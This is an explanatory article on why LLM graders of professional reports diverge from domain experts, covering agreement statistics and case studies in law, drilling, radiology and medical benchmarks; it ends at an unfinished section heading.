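# Why LLM graders of written reports diverge from domain experts, and what closes the gap

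## How a language model grades a report and how its agreement with experts is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM grader is an LLM prompted to score a piece of written work, comment on it, or both. The work might be an essay, a clinical summary, a legal judgment or a technical report. Much of the appeal is low cost. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) paid about $0.19 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to grade 47 student essays in ten seconds. Each of the administrative assistants they hired for comparison needed about five hours to grade the same number. But an LLM grader's scores and comments often differ from those of a domain expert, someone who is qualified in the work's field and practises in it.

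Using language models as graders became common in 2023. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and studied it systematically, with GPT-4 as the main grader of chatbot answers. Other groups tried similar methods in the same months. Older automatic measures scored a text by its similarity to a reference text, which works badly when two good answers can share few words.

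### One grading call

Take an invented report on a household well:

> We sampled the well on 3 May. Nitrate measured 62 milligrams per litre; the limit is 50. We found no harmful bacteria, and the water was clear and odourless. We conclude that the water is safe to drink and recommend another test in twelve months.

To grade the report, a program combines several pieces of text into one prompt. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a guide to documenting such set-ups, lists the usual pieces: a role, an instruction, the criteria and their definitions, sometimes examples or reference material, the work itself and the format of the output. For the well report, the role might be "water-quality specialist" and the instruction "grade this report for a householder". The rubric, the written standard for the grader to apply, might describe each score from 1 to 6. A reference answer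 could follow, in the form of a good report on the same measurements that concludes nobody should drink the water until treatment has lowered the nitrate. The prompt would end with the report to be graded and a request for a short comment and a whole-number score.

The model generates its reply from left to right. Suppose the reply praises the report's clear structure and complete measurements, suggests adding a line on the sampling method, and ends with a score of 5. A program extracts the 5 and stores it. A water specialist would more likely give a 1, because the report's own figures contradict its conclusion.

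Small choices in this procedure can matter. Dev and colleagues print a template for Prometheus, a family of models trained specifically for grading, that puts the feedback before the score, so the model's own comment is part of its input when it produces the score. They also set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero, so that repeated calls give nearly the same result. Some set-ups compute a result from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible score or choice, instead of reading the score from the reply.

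Giving the grader a reference answer can change its verdict. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of chatbot answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders, and counted how often it accepted a wrong answer as correct. It did so in 14 of 20 judgments with the ordinary prompt, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference answer that GPT-4 had written beforehand. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answers in the prompt misled it. Twenty judgments by a 2023 model can't establish current error rates, but they show that a model can miss an error while grading even when it can solve the problem itself.

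The grading described so far scores one text at a time, which researchers call pointwise grading. In pairwise grading, the model receives two texts and picks the better one or declares a tie. Given the well report and a second version that warns against drinking the water, a pairwise grader only has to pick the second. This is often easier than scoring, but it doesn't show whether either report is good enough, so someone deciding whether to send out a particular report needs a pointwise score. Comparing every pair also takes many more judgments, since 100 reports make 4,950 pairs. However, Zheng and colleagues note that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise choices when the grading model changes.

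### Overall scores, separate scores and checklists

A holistic rubric calls for a single overall score. The one that Dev and colleagues used for student essays runs from 1 to 6 and describes each level in one paragraph covering point of view, evidence, organisation, vocabulary and grammar. It doesn't state how much each of these counts, so the grader has to decide. A grader can give the well report a 5 by letting three tidy sentences outweigh one fatal one.

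With an analytic rubric, the grader scores several dimensions separately. The well report might earn 5 for completeness, 6 for accuracy of measurement, 6 for clarity and 1 for soundness of the conclusion. The flaw is now visible, but the average is 4.5, and anyone who sees only the average will think the report is decent. The aggregation rule, which combines the scores into one verdict, therefore matters as much as the dimensions. If the rule requires at least 3 on every dimension, the report fails.

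A checklist breaks the standard into yes/no questions, such as "Does the conclusion follow from the comparison with the limits?" Dev and colleagues used a version in which the model scored one item per call as 0 or 1 and a program added up the scores. Four yeses out of five can mean 80% or a fail, depending on the rule for combining the answers.

### Agreement on pass and fail

Once an expert and an LLM grader have judged the same work, the simplest comparison is percentage agreement, the share of items on which the two verdicts match. It can mislead badly. Suppose that both judge 100 reports:

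| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 83 | 12 | 95 |
| Grader fails | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The model and the expert agree on 83 + 3 = 86 reports, or 86%. But a program that passed every report would agree with this expert on 85% of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Its formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. Here the grader passes 95% of reports and the expert 85%. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would pass 0.95 × 0.85 = 80.75% of the reports and both would fail 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75%, so p_e is 0.815. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.815) / (1 − 0.815), or about 0.24. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Of the 18.5 percentage points that lay between chance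 and perfection, this grader gained 4.5.

The same raw agreement can give a poor kappa or a good one, depending on how common failing work is. If the expert and the grader each passed half of the reports and still agreed on 86%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.72. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, call this effect the kappa paradox and warn against comparing kappas between studies except in broad terms.

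*Balanced Accuracy*, a 2025 paper on choosing LLM graders, argues that when the correct verdicts are known, a grader should be judged by how well it does on each class of work, and correcting for chance is irrelevant. This objection is stronger where the expert's verdict is the truth than where it is one opinion among several. Either way, two rates should be reported alongside kappa. The pass rate on correct work is the share of expert-approved reports that the grader also passes, here 83 of 85, or 98%. The catch rate is the share of flawed reports that the grader fails, here 3 of 15, or 20%. Together they show that 12 of the grader's 14 errors were passing flawed reports, which neither the 86% agreement nor the kappa of 0.24 reveals.

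Published figures show the same gap between raw and corrected agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models, including several released that spring, on MT-Bench, the set of chatbot comparisons built by Zheng and colleagues. Raw agreement was about 85%, but kappa was only about 0.48. Correcting for chance can't explain the whole drop, because 85% agreement on verdicts split evenly between two answers would still give a kappa of 0.70. The rest probably comes from comparisons that the human called a tie, which the raw figure leaves out. When two studies report "agreement", it therefore helps to check whether they counted the same items.

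### Agreement on scores

Scores on a scale raise a further problem, because a grader can put work in the right order and still get the level wrong. Suppose that an expert and a grader score four reports out of 10:

| Report | Expert | Grader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 | +5 |
| B | 4 | 7.5 | +3.5 |
| C | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| D | 8 | 8.5 | +0.5 |

Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line:

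r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x and y are the two raters' scores and x̄ and ȳ their averages. For these four reports r is exactly 1, the maximum, since each extra 2 points from the expert brings an extra half point from the grader. Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients, which compare only the order, also come to 1.

The mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between the grader's and the expert's scores, regardless of direction: (5 + 3.5 + 2 + 0.5) / 4 = 2.75 points. Studies that combine different scales usually normalise it, for example by dividing by the width of the scale. Signed bias is the average of grader score minus expert score, so a positive value means a lenient grader. Here it is also 2.75, because the grader's score is always higher than the expert's. But a grader that scores half the reports 3 points too high and the other half 3 points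 too low has a signed bias of zero and a mean absolute error of 3.

Whether the perfect correlation or the error of 2.75 matters more depends on how the scores are used. A funder who wants the best of the four proposals can rely on this grader, but a licensing board with a pass mark of 5 cannot, because the grader passes all four and the expert passes only two. Subtracting 2.75 from each of the grader's scores would still leave an average error of 1.5 points, because its scores span only 1.5 points while the expert's span 6. Geijer and colleagues make the same distinction between consistency and absolute agreement, and advise against using a correlation in place of an agreement measure.

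Two measures are sensitive to both order and level. Quadratic weighted kappa adapts Cohen's kappa to ordered scores by weighting each disagreement by the square of its distance, so that a gap of three levels costs nine times as much as a gap of one:

κ_w = 1 − Σ(w × O) / Σ(w × E)

Here O is the observed share of items with each combination of scores, E is the share expected by chance, and w is the squared difference between the two scores. The formula gives 0.19 for the four reports.

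Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form, α = 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters, for categories as well as scores, and when some raters have skipped some items. With squared distances, alpha for the four reports is 0.00, which means that the two scores for the same report lie about as far apart as two scores drawn at random from all eight. Alpha is lower than weighted kappa because kappa calculates chance disagreement from each rater's own distribution of scores, so part of the grader's leniency counts as expected disagreement. Alpha treats the raters as interchangeable. Four reports are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the same data give a correlation of 1, a weighted kappa of 0.19 and an alpha of 0, so a study that reports only the correlation leaves out most of the information about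 agreement.

### Why expert grades are the standard

Open-ended work usually has no answer key. A reader of the well report wants to know whether a competent water specialist would endorse it, and the most direct evidence is such a specialist's grade. A grader's agreement with itself is no substitute, because an LLM that wrongly gives the well report a 5 every time also agrees with itself. Norman and colleagues found that two models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly (reliability above 0.95) but favoured whichever answer was in a particular position in about 69% and 63% of comparisons, even though each pair appeared in both orders.

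But expert grades contain measurement error too. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) points out that early work justified LLM graders mainly by their correlation with human ratings, which were often collected with vague instructions and undefined criteria. It also matters who the raters were. The 58 "expert-level" raters in Zheng and colleagues' study were mostly graduate students, who may judge chatbot answers well but are not domain experts in the sense used here.

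Researchers then have to combine several experts' grades into one standard, and the method they choose can change the measured agreement a lot. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, describes a grader whose agreement was 0.83 when it had to match at least one expert and 0.51 when it had to match the majority. For one set of biology questions, Dev and colleagues averaged the grades of three biologists with doctorates. For another set, only one biologist graded each item, so we don't know how closely a second would have agreed.

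This is why the experts' agreement with each other has to be reported alongside the grader's agreement with them. A grader's kappa of 0.5 is poor if two experts reach 0.8 with each other, but about as good as can be expected if they also reach 0.5. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had five experts label the same items and compares the grader's kappa with the range of kappas across the ten pairs of experts. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a formal test. A model that passes an initial correlation screen counts as human-like if its average kappa with the human raters is within one standard deviation of the humans' own average, which was 0.801.

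A grader's agreement with experts must be measured in the same way as experts' agreement with each other. The average of three experts' scores contains less random error than any one expert's score, so a grader measured against the average has an easier target than an expert measured against a single colleague. Zheng and colleagues used individual judgments for both comparisons and found that GPT-4 agreed with humans 85% of the time, while humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%.

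Even when a grader agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other, its disagreements may follow a different pattern. When two experts differ on borderline reports, each may be the harsher one some of the time, whereas the grader may be too lenient nearly every time it differs from an expert. The signed bias and the catch rate can distinguish these two patterns.

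## Cases in which experts and a language model graded the same professional work

Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears disputes over public contracts. Lawyers who apply to join it take an exam, and in the written part they have 120 minutes to write a reasoned judgment from a set of facts. A candidate passes with at least 50 points out of 100 and no cardinal errors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the 2025 exam after the human candidates had finished. The Chamber's examining committee and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, each graded the three judgments.

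The candidates were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a much smaller open model trained mainly on Polish text. Unlike the human candidates, all three could search legal commentary and past rulings. The research team didn't know the case in advance and submitted what each system produced in a single pass.

GPT-4o was given detailed guidance for grading. Its prompt told it to act as a senior adjudicator and listed eight criteria with their maximum points, taken from the committee's documents. The prompt also set out the correct analysis of the case in twelve points, including who should win and under which provision. GPT-4o had to list the deficiencies that justified each score.

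### Three judgments, graded twice

| Category (maximum) | GPT-4.1: committee | GPT-4.1: GPT-4o | Claude: committee | Claude: GPT-4o | Bielik: committee | Bielik: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 | 15 | 10 | 18 | 1 | 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Factual analysis (30) | 5 | 27 | 8 | 27 | 4 | 25 |
| Logic flow (10) | 7 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
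| Legal terminology (5) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Vocabulary (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Clarity (2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Style (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total (100)** | **37** | **88** | **30** | **90** | **8** | **85** |

The committee failed all three judgments and would have disqualified them for fundamental errors regardless of their total scores. GPT-4o scored all three far above the pass mark, with a signed bias of almost 63 points on a 100-point scale.

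Across the three texts, GPT-4o gave 188 more points than the committee, and 146 of them were in the rows for legal provisions and factual analysis. The four language categories at the bottom, worth 10 points together, account for only 7 of the 188. For the two stronger texts, the language totals were 7 from the committee and 8 from GPT-4o. The row for logic flow needs some caution because the prompt asked GPT-4o to judge only the wording and enforceability of the final ruling.

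GPT-4o's scores also differed little between texts. The committee scored GPT-4.1 higher than Bielik by 29 points, while GPT-4o scored it higher by only 3. GPT-4o gave every text a 28 for legal provisions, the category where an expert's knowledge counts most.

The comments help explain the scores. The dispute concerned a bidder whose offer the contracting authority had rejected because a document was incomplete. According to the answer key, the authority should have asked for the missing pages under Article 107(2) of the procurement law. Bielik's judgment instead relied on Article 107(3), which concerns a ban on supplementing documents, and the committee concluded that it had misidentified the core legal issue. GPT-4o noticed the wrong paragraph number but underestimated its importance, calling it a "minor discrepancy" and deducting two points out of 30.

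GPT-4o also missed some faults altogether. The committee found that the judgment Claude wrote misapplied several provisions and cited articles that don't exist. In grading the use of provisions, GPT-4o complained only that some were "not fully elaborated, though correctly referenced". Some of the missed faults didn't require deep legal interpretation to find. The judgment Bielik wrote lacked signatures and a complete header, and was dated before the appeal it decided. Under the criterion for construction, GPT-4o was supposed to check that all mandatory components were present, but it gave the judgment 15 points out of 20 and complained about the numbering of sections.

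The graders could give the same score for opposite reasons. Both gave Bielik 1 point out of 2 for clarity, but the committee found the text too brief to understand, while GPT-4o called it verbose.

Part of the gap may come from the prompt, which included neither the rule about cardinal errors nor the number of points to deduct for a wrong legal basis. GPT-4o had to decide for itself how serious such errors were, which human examiners learn from practice. Still, the criterion was "correct selection and interpretation" of the law, and it is hard to see how an answer that cites non-existent articles could earn 28 out of 30 under it.

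### How far the Polish result can be trusted

The study covers three texts on one legal case and one grading model that newer ones have since replaced. It doesn't show how a 2026 model would do with the same prompt. It also includes no judgment that the committee approved. If GPT-4o had also graded a few successful human candidates, scores of 95 would mean that its grades still carry some information about quality, while scores of 88 would mean that they carry almost none.

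The committee also knew that AI had written the texts. Karp and colleagues had planned a blind comparison, but legal restrictions on disclosing the exam questions prevented it. The judges said the texts were so much worse than human work that knowing their origin made no difference, though a prejudiced committee might sincerely say the same. Prejudice may have lowered the scores somewhat, but even if it had lowered each one by 15 points, the average gap would still be 48 points. Some faults, such as a missing signature, also don't depend on who wrote the judgment.

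The paper also describes the errors inconsistently. One passage faults Claude for naming one adjudicator when the case needed three, while another says the case needed one and all three models named three. This doesn't affect the large differences in the table, but it means the list of errors isn't a perfect record of the committee's objections to each text.

The judges on the committee admitted that the texts had also looked legally sound to them at first glance, and one said of GPT-4.1's judgment that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Their scores reflect a closer reading, while GPT-4o's are close to what one might expect from someone who stopped after the first glance, although the study can't establish that the model arrived at them this way.

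### When the grader only has to choose

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski et al., 2024) compared GPT-4 with human experts as graders in dietetics and mental health. GPT-4 picked the better of two answers, one by GPT-4o and one by GPT-3.5, an older and weaker OpenAI model. It gave no marks, so it couldn't be too generous. Registered dietitians and clinical psychologists compared the same pairs, and both the experts and GPT-4 explained their choices.

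When prompted to answer as an expert in the field, GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians on overall preference 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64% of the time. Without that instruction, the figures were 64% and 60%. The experts agreed with one another 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health, which is 7 and 8 percentage points more often than GPT-4 agreed with them under the better prompt.

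If every rater had to pick one of two answers, random choices would agree about 50% of the time. Dietitians agreed with each other 25 percentage points more often than that, and GPT-4 agreed with them 18 points more often. In mental health, the corresponding figures were 22 and 14 points. Chance agreement would be higher than 50% if the experts and GPT-4 both mostly preferred GPT-4o's answers.

Agreement varied with the field and the type of task, and Szymanski and colleagues conclude that experts need to stay involved where the work depends on specialised knowledge. Their study used pairwise choices and the Polish one used total marks, so the gaps aren't directly comparable, although theirs looks milder. The Polish totals can be converted into pairwise choices. The committee and GPT-4o both rank GPT-4.1 and Claude above Bielik, but they disagree about which of those two is better. That is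 agreement on two of three pairs, or 67%, almost the same rate as for the dietitians, even though GPT-4o passed three judgments that the experts considered unfit. A grader can therefore agree with experts on between 60% and 70% of pairwise choices and still mark very poorly. The pairwise design could not have revealed whether GPT-4 would have marked the diet advice badly.

### Numbers and technical terms

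*LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text* (Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) tested grading against a correct reference text, which might be easier than grading without one. The test used daily drilling reports, the terse logs of what happened in an oil or gas well. A system generates the log sentences from sensor data, and an LLM grader scores each one from 0 to 10 against the reference sentence. Drilling experts provided the standard for comparison.

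Sengupta, El Khair and colleagues give examples in *LiveDrill*, a companion project on the generating system. One reference sentence describes lowering a 12¼-inch steerable drilling assembly from 6,213 to 6,401 feet. The generated version has a 12½-inch hole, a different kind of tool and depths of 6,250 to 6,350 feet, and it adds a drilling operation that isn't in the reference. Both lines begin with the same abbreviation for lowering equipment into the hole and give similar figures, so someone who didn't know the trade might well call them close. An engineer who relied on the log would get the wrong tool, size and depths.

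Benzine and colleagues compared three ways of asking for the score:

- a short prompt that requests one number;
- a prompt with eight weighted criteria, where the model also works out the total;
- the same eight criteria, with a separate program to combine the results.

The heaviest criterion, at 50%, is whether the main operation matches, and the lightest visible one, at 6.25%, covers remaining details such as a tight hole or lost drilling fluid. A sentence that names the right operation but gets everything else wrong should therefore receive 5 out of 10. An expert might accept that for a rough activity log but reject it for a safety record, so the weights reflect a professional judgment.

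Models with at least 70 billion parameters could follow the constraints of the field, and their grades came much closer to the experts' with the structured prompts than with the short one. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) Smaller models failed to track numbers and terminology even when the prompt spelled out the criteria. Structured prompts could make their grades worse, because a small model would misjudge individual criteria and the weighting would carry those errors into the total. Benzine and colleagues attribute this to a lack of reasoning capacity, which is plausible, but comparing models by size doesn't separate reasoning from the other things large models do better. They also recommend using ordinary software for the arithmetic.

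*LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text* reports that even among the larger graders, changes to the prompt and to the way scores were combined caused large shifts in reliability and calibration. The boundary at 70 billion parameters applies to models from 2025 and has probably moved since. The finding more likely to last is that a detailed rubric helped only graders that could apply its individual criteria.

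### Summaries of patient records

Hospitals often can't send patient records to an outside company, so they have a reason to run smaller models on their own machines. A Moscow team did this in a radiology study, *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge* (Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026). Six language models each summarised the Russian-language records of 30 patients who had had abdominal scans, producing 180 summaries for radiologists. Eighteen radiologists with 1 to 17 years of experience rated the summaries in groups of three that agreed on a joint score. Six other set-ups then graded the same summaries, using open models of about 21 to 33 billion parameters, well below the size that the drilling study found necessary. One of the six graders, Qwen3-32B, had also written some of the summaries.

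Borisov and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, which compares the order in which raters place the items. It runs from 0 to 1, but its zero point is misleading. With two raters, here the expert group and one grader,

W = (1 + ρ) / 2

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. A W of 0.5 therefore means no correlation at all. The table gives the range across the six graders on a 5-point scale, with the equivalent correlations. For hallucinations, meaning information in the summary that the record doesn't support, the answer was yes or no and the range covers two versions of the prompt.

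| Criterion | W, lowest to highest grader | Equivalent rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.61 to 0.76 | 0.22 to 0.52 |
| Completeness | 0.61 to 0.73 | 0.22 to 0.46 |
| Coherence and structure | 0.55 to 0.63 | 0.10 to 0.26 |
| Redundancy | 0.45 to 0.64 | −0.10 to 0.28 |
| Grammar and terminology | 0.56 to 0.61 | 0.12 to 0.22 |
| Hallucinations | 0.37 to 0.55 | −0.26 to 0.10 |

The conversion from W to rank correlation assumes the usual correction for tied scores. Without it, W would be lower for a yes/no question however closely the graders agreed, so the negative values in the last row may exaggerate the disagreement. The best overall W was 0.66, from the model Mistral-Small-3.1. This corresponds to a modest rank correlation of 0.32, though Borisov and colleagues describe their best configurations as reaching moderate to high consistency.

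The weak agreement on grammar is compatible with the Polish exam, where language was the one area on which the graders nearly agreed. The Polish figures show that the levels of the marks matched, while W measures only whether graders rank the texts in the same order. The radiologists gave most summaries high marks for grammar and terminology, averaging 4.4 out of 5, against 3.3 for completeness. When nearly all the texts are good, their marks differ little, so a grader could closely match the experts' level while ranking the texts almost at random. Because W ignores the level of the marks, it also can't show whether these graders were lenient.

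Radiologists also disagree about what is redundant in a summary. One who works with cancer patients wants it to include courses of therapy and tumour markers, while one who reads preventive screenings considers those details clutter. Some of the experts wanted a list of the patient's medications and others didn't. The joint score doesn't show these differences, so a grader that departs from it on redundancy may match the view of a radiologist whom the group overruled.

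Mistral, like Bielik, had trouble weighing faults. It scored the completeness of one summary on four scales and gave it 3 out of 4, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 7 and 4 out of 10, though its explanations listed the same deficiencies each time. The inconsistencies were more pronounced on the longer scales, but no scale length was best for every criterion. When the prompt described every point of the scale in detail, the graders tended to be too harsh, marking down a whole summary because one or more elements were missing, even if the text conveyed most of the information correctly. This fullest description did not give the best overall agreement for any of the six graders.

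Training on the local language may help. T-Pro 2.0 is a version of Qwen3-32B trained further on Russian text. Its overall agreement with the radiologists was 0.02 to 0.05 higher than the original's on the 4-, 5- and 7-point scales, but 0.02 lower on the 10-point scale.

### Checking a text against its source

The results on patient records don't show that LLM graders are more accurate at checking whether a reference text supports a statement than at scoring quality on several criteria, at least for graders of that size and records of 2,000 to 4,600 words. *DTScribe* (2026), which describes a system for building technical reporting models, suggests that graders are probably more accurate at the first task. Spotting invented facts also looks like the simplest task in the radiology study, since the grader has the full record and needs no clinical opinion.

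LLM graders missed errors in some summaries and flagged acceptable statements in others. One summary added that a patient abused alcohol, which was not in the record, and the grader flagged nothing. Another correctly described a chest X-ray of 4 April 2025, but the grader marked this as an error on the grounds that the record contained only one from 2021. A third replaced "squamous cell carcinoma" of the lung with "non-small-cell lung cancer", which the grader marked as unsupported. Squamous cell carcinoma is a type of non-small-cell lung cancer, so the summary had interpreted the record without contradicting it. A grader needs medical knowledge to recognize this and a radiologist's understanding of the task to judge whether the lost detail matters. Graders did catch some inventions, including respiratory complaints attributed to a patient who had come in with abdominal pain. Borisov and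 colleagues nevertheless advise against using LLM graders to search for hallucinations in difficult medical texts.

Repeating the grading wouldn't expose mistakes of this kind. *DTScribe* warns of "stable yet misaligned" evaluations, and its developers use the scores as a stand-in for expert judgment during development. Their system works in a technical field, where the model grading its output may favour polished writing over correct terminology. This warning comes from practice, not measurement, but the Polish scores of 85, 88 and 90 are consistent with such a grader.

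Single cases like these can refute general claims, but they are much less useful for estimating rates. The Polish exam shows that a rubric and a correct answer are not enough to make every capable model catch disqualifying errors. GPT-4o passed all three flawed judgments, but a grader that passes only 37% of flawed judgments would still pass three in a row about one time in twenty. The three judgments also shared a case, a prompt and a grader, so they provide less evidence than three independent trials would. Estimating how often graders and experts disagree requires agreement figures pooled over many more texts and fields.

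## Agreement figures across fields, and how far experts agree with one another

The largest collection of such figures comes from medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* covers 134 studies from January 2023 to February 2026 in which an LLM graded clinical or other medical output. Some of them compared the grader with human experts and published one of three common measures:

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
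|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation (Pearson or Spearman) | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

The rows come from different sets of studies, so the small gap between the first two medians doesn't mean chance agreement was low. One study that published both measures reported raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59. The tasks also vary too much for a median to describe a typical grader, and the review doesn't present it as a pooled estimate.

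The highest agreement, 0.96, came from four models that jointly scored multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines. A grader that checked 13,290 individual statements in hospital summaries reached 0.89, and one that rated counselling responses reached 0.73. Grading a whole report is probably closer to rating a counselling response than to scoring a multiple-choice question, so 0.83 is likely too high for reports. Agreement on sound material can also be a poor predictor of agreement on flawed material. In one study, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it validated medical concepts, but only 0.24 on concepts the researchers had altered.

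One grader's agreement with experts fell from 0.83 to 0.51 when only the standard changed, from matching at least one expert to matching the majority. Matching at least one expert is easy, and it gets easier with every expert added. When experts disagree on a yes/no question, either answer passes. If three experts answered such a question independently and each matched the grader half the time, the grader would match at least one of them 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the time.

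### Physicians judging the same answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well language models answer health questions. Physicians wrote the criteria, such as whether an answer advises going to hospital in an emergency, and a grader marks each criterion as met or not met. To check the grader, physicians also marked a large sample. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses this sample of 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. Each of its 29,511 cases pairs one answer with one criterion, and 94% have judgments from exactly two physicians.

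The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases. Because 77% of all verdicts were "met", two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so kappa is only about 0.36. Two physicians also judged the same 911 items in a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026). They agreed on a similar share, 75.6%, but kappa was 0.51, which implies a chance agreement of only about 50%.

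Both kappas are lower than any of the ten in the healthcare review. That doesn't mean LLM graders agree with physicians more than physicians agree with each other, because many of the reviewed tasks were easier and some used consensus labels as the standard.

On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Both kinds of agreement ranged from 55% to 75%. The benchmark summarizes agreement with macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts, so a grader can't score well just by giving the more common verdict. The F1 for "not met", for example, combines the share of the grader's "not met" verdicts that the physician also gave with the share of the physician's "not met" verdicts that the grader also gave. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, while physicians compared with each other scored 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation.

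### How disagreement limits a grader's score

When two physicians give opposite verdicts on a case, a grader can match only one of them. Even a perfect grader would therefore lose half of the disputed cases. With 22.5% of cases in dispute, its highest possible agreement with individual physicians is

77.5% + (22.5% / 2) = 88.75%

Improving the model cannot raise this limit. The limit is also well above 77.5%, the rate at which the physicians agree with each other, so a grader could exceed that rate and still make mistakes on cases where both physicians gave the same verdict.

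Borgohain and Mariathas argue that GPT-4.1's 0.709 results from this cap, not from a limitation of the model. Their data support only part of this. Treating all the cases as a single pool with two physicians each gives an expected macro F1 of about 0.68 between two physicians and a maximum of about 0.86 for a grader. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but disagreement between physicians doesn't explain the gap between 0.71 and 0.86.

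Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model to find out where the disagreement comes from. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the verdicts, differences between criteria for 15.8%, and everything else for 81.8%. A few harsh markers therefore explain little of the disagreement, and removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

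The paper describes the 81.8% as case-specific noise, which overstates the noise. Its model has no term for the answer being judged, so the 81.8% also includes real differences between good and bad answers, on which both physicians agreed. The 22.5% disagreement rate implies that about 62% of all variation in the verdicts, still the majority, comes from differences between physicians judging the same case.

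Missing information made disagreement more likely. A separate group of physicians had tagged some of the conversations by type of uncertainty:

| Type of uncertainty | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Doctors can agree that the evidence on a treatment is unsettled and that a good answer should say so. They have more trouble agreeing on dosing advice when the patient's age is missing. This suggests that clearer cases would reduce disagreement, although the tags explained only about 3% of it. Medical specialty, answer length and the wording of the criterion explained even less.

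No physician judged the same case twice, so it isn't known how much of the disagreement comes from individual physicians' inconsistency and how much from lasting differences of opinion. Breast biopsy research cited by Borgohain and Mariathas suggests that inconsistency can be considerable. Pathologists matched the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall and 48% for atypia, a borderline finding. When pathologists looked at the same atypia slide again, they repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time.

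### Lay raters and LLM graders compared with clinicians

Experts who disagree with one another can still share a skill that other people lack. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. The model wrote one reply with no special instruction, one as a close friend and one as a licensed therapist. Two LLM graders, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, recorded which of nine behaviours each reply contained, using definitions the team had developed with a clinical psychologist. Clinically trained raters and lay raters recruited online also judged replies.

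Both LLM graders substantially agreed with the clinically trained raters. The lay raters agreed poorly with the clinically trained raters on endorsement, which is when a reply accepts the user's account of what happened or who is to blame. For example, a reply can comfort someone whose sister forgot a birthday without endorsing the view that the sister is selfish. A majority vote of lay raters found only 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters had identified, and correctly labeled 86% of the replies that had no endorsement.

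The friend instruction increased endorsement and the therapist instruction reduced it, but lay raters found the two kinds of reply about equally helpful. A developer who relied on their ratings would have missed the difference.

An LLM can therefore agree with trained people more closely than the public does, at least when it has clear definitions and has to decide whether a behaviour is present. Chi and colleagues didn't ask the graders whether a reply was good therapy, which would have required weighing the behaviours against each other. Their result also limits what we can infer from studies that validate graders against crowd workers, because a grader that matches the crowd may miss the same things.

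### Three bar examiners and 26 language models

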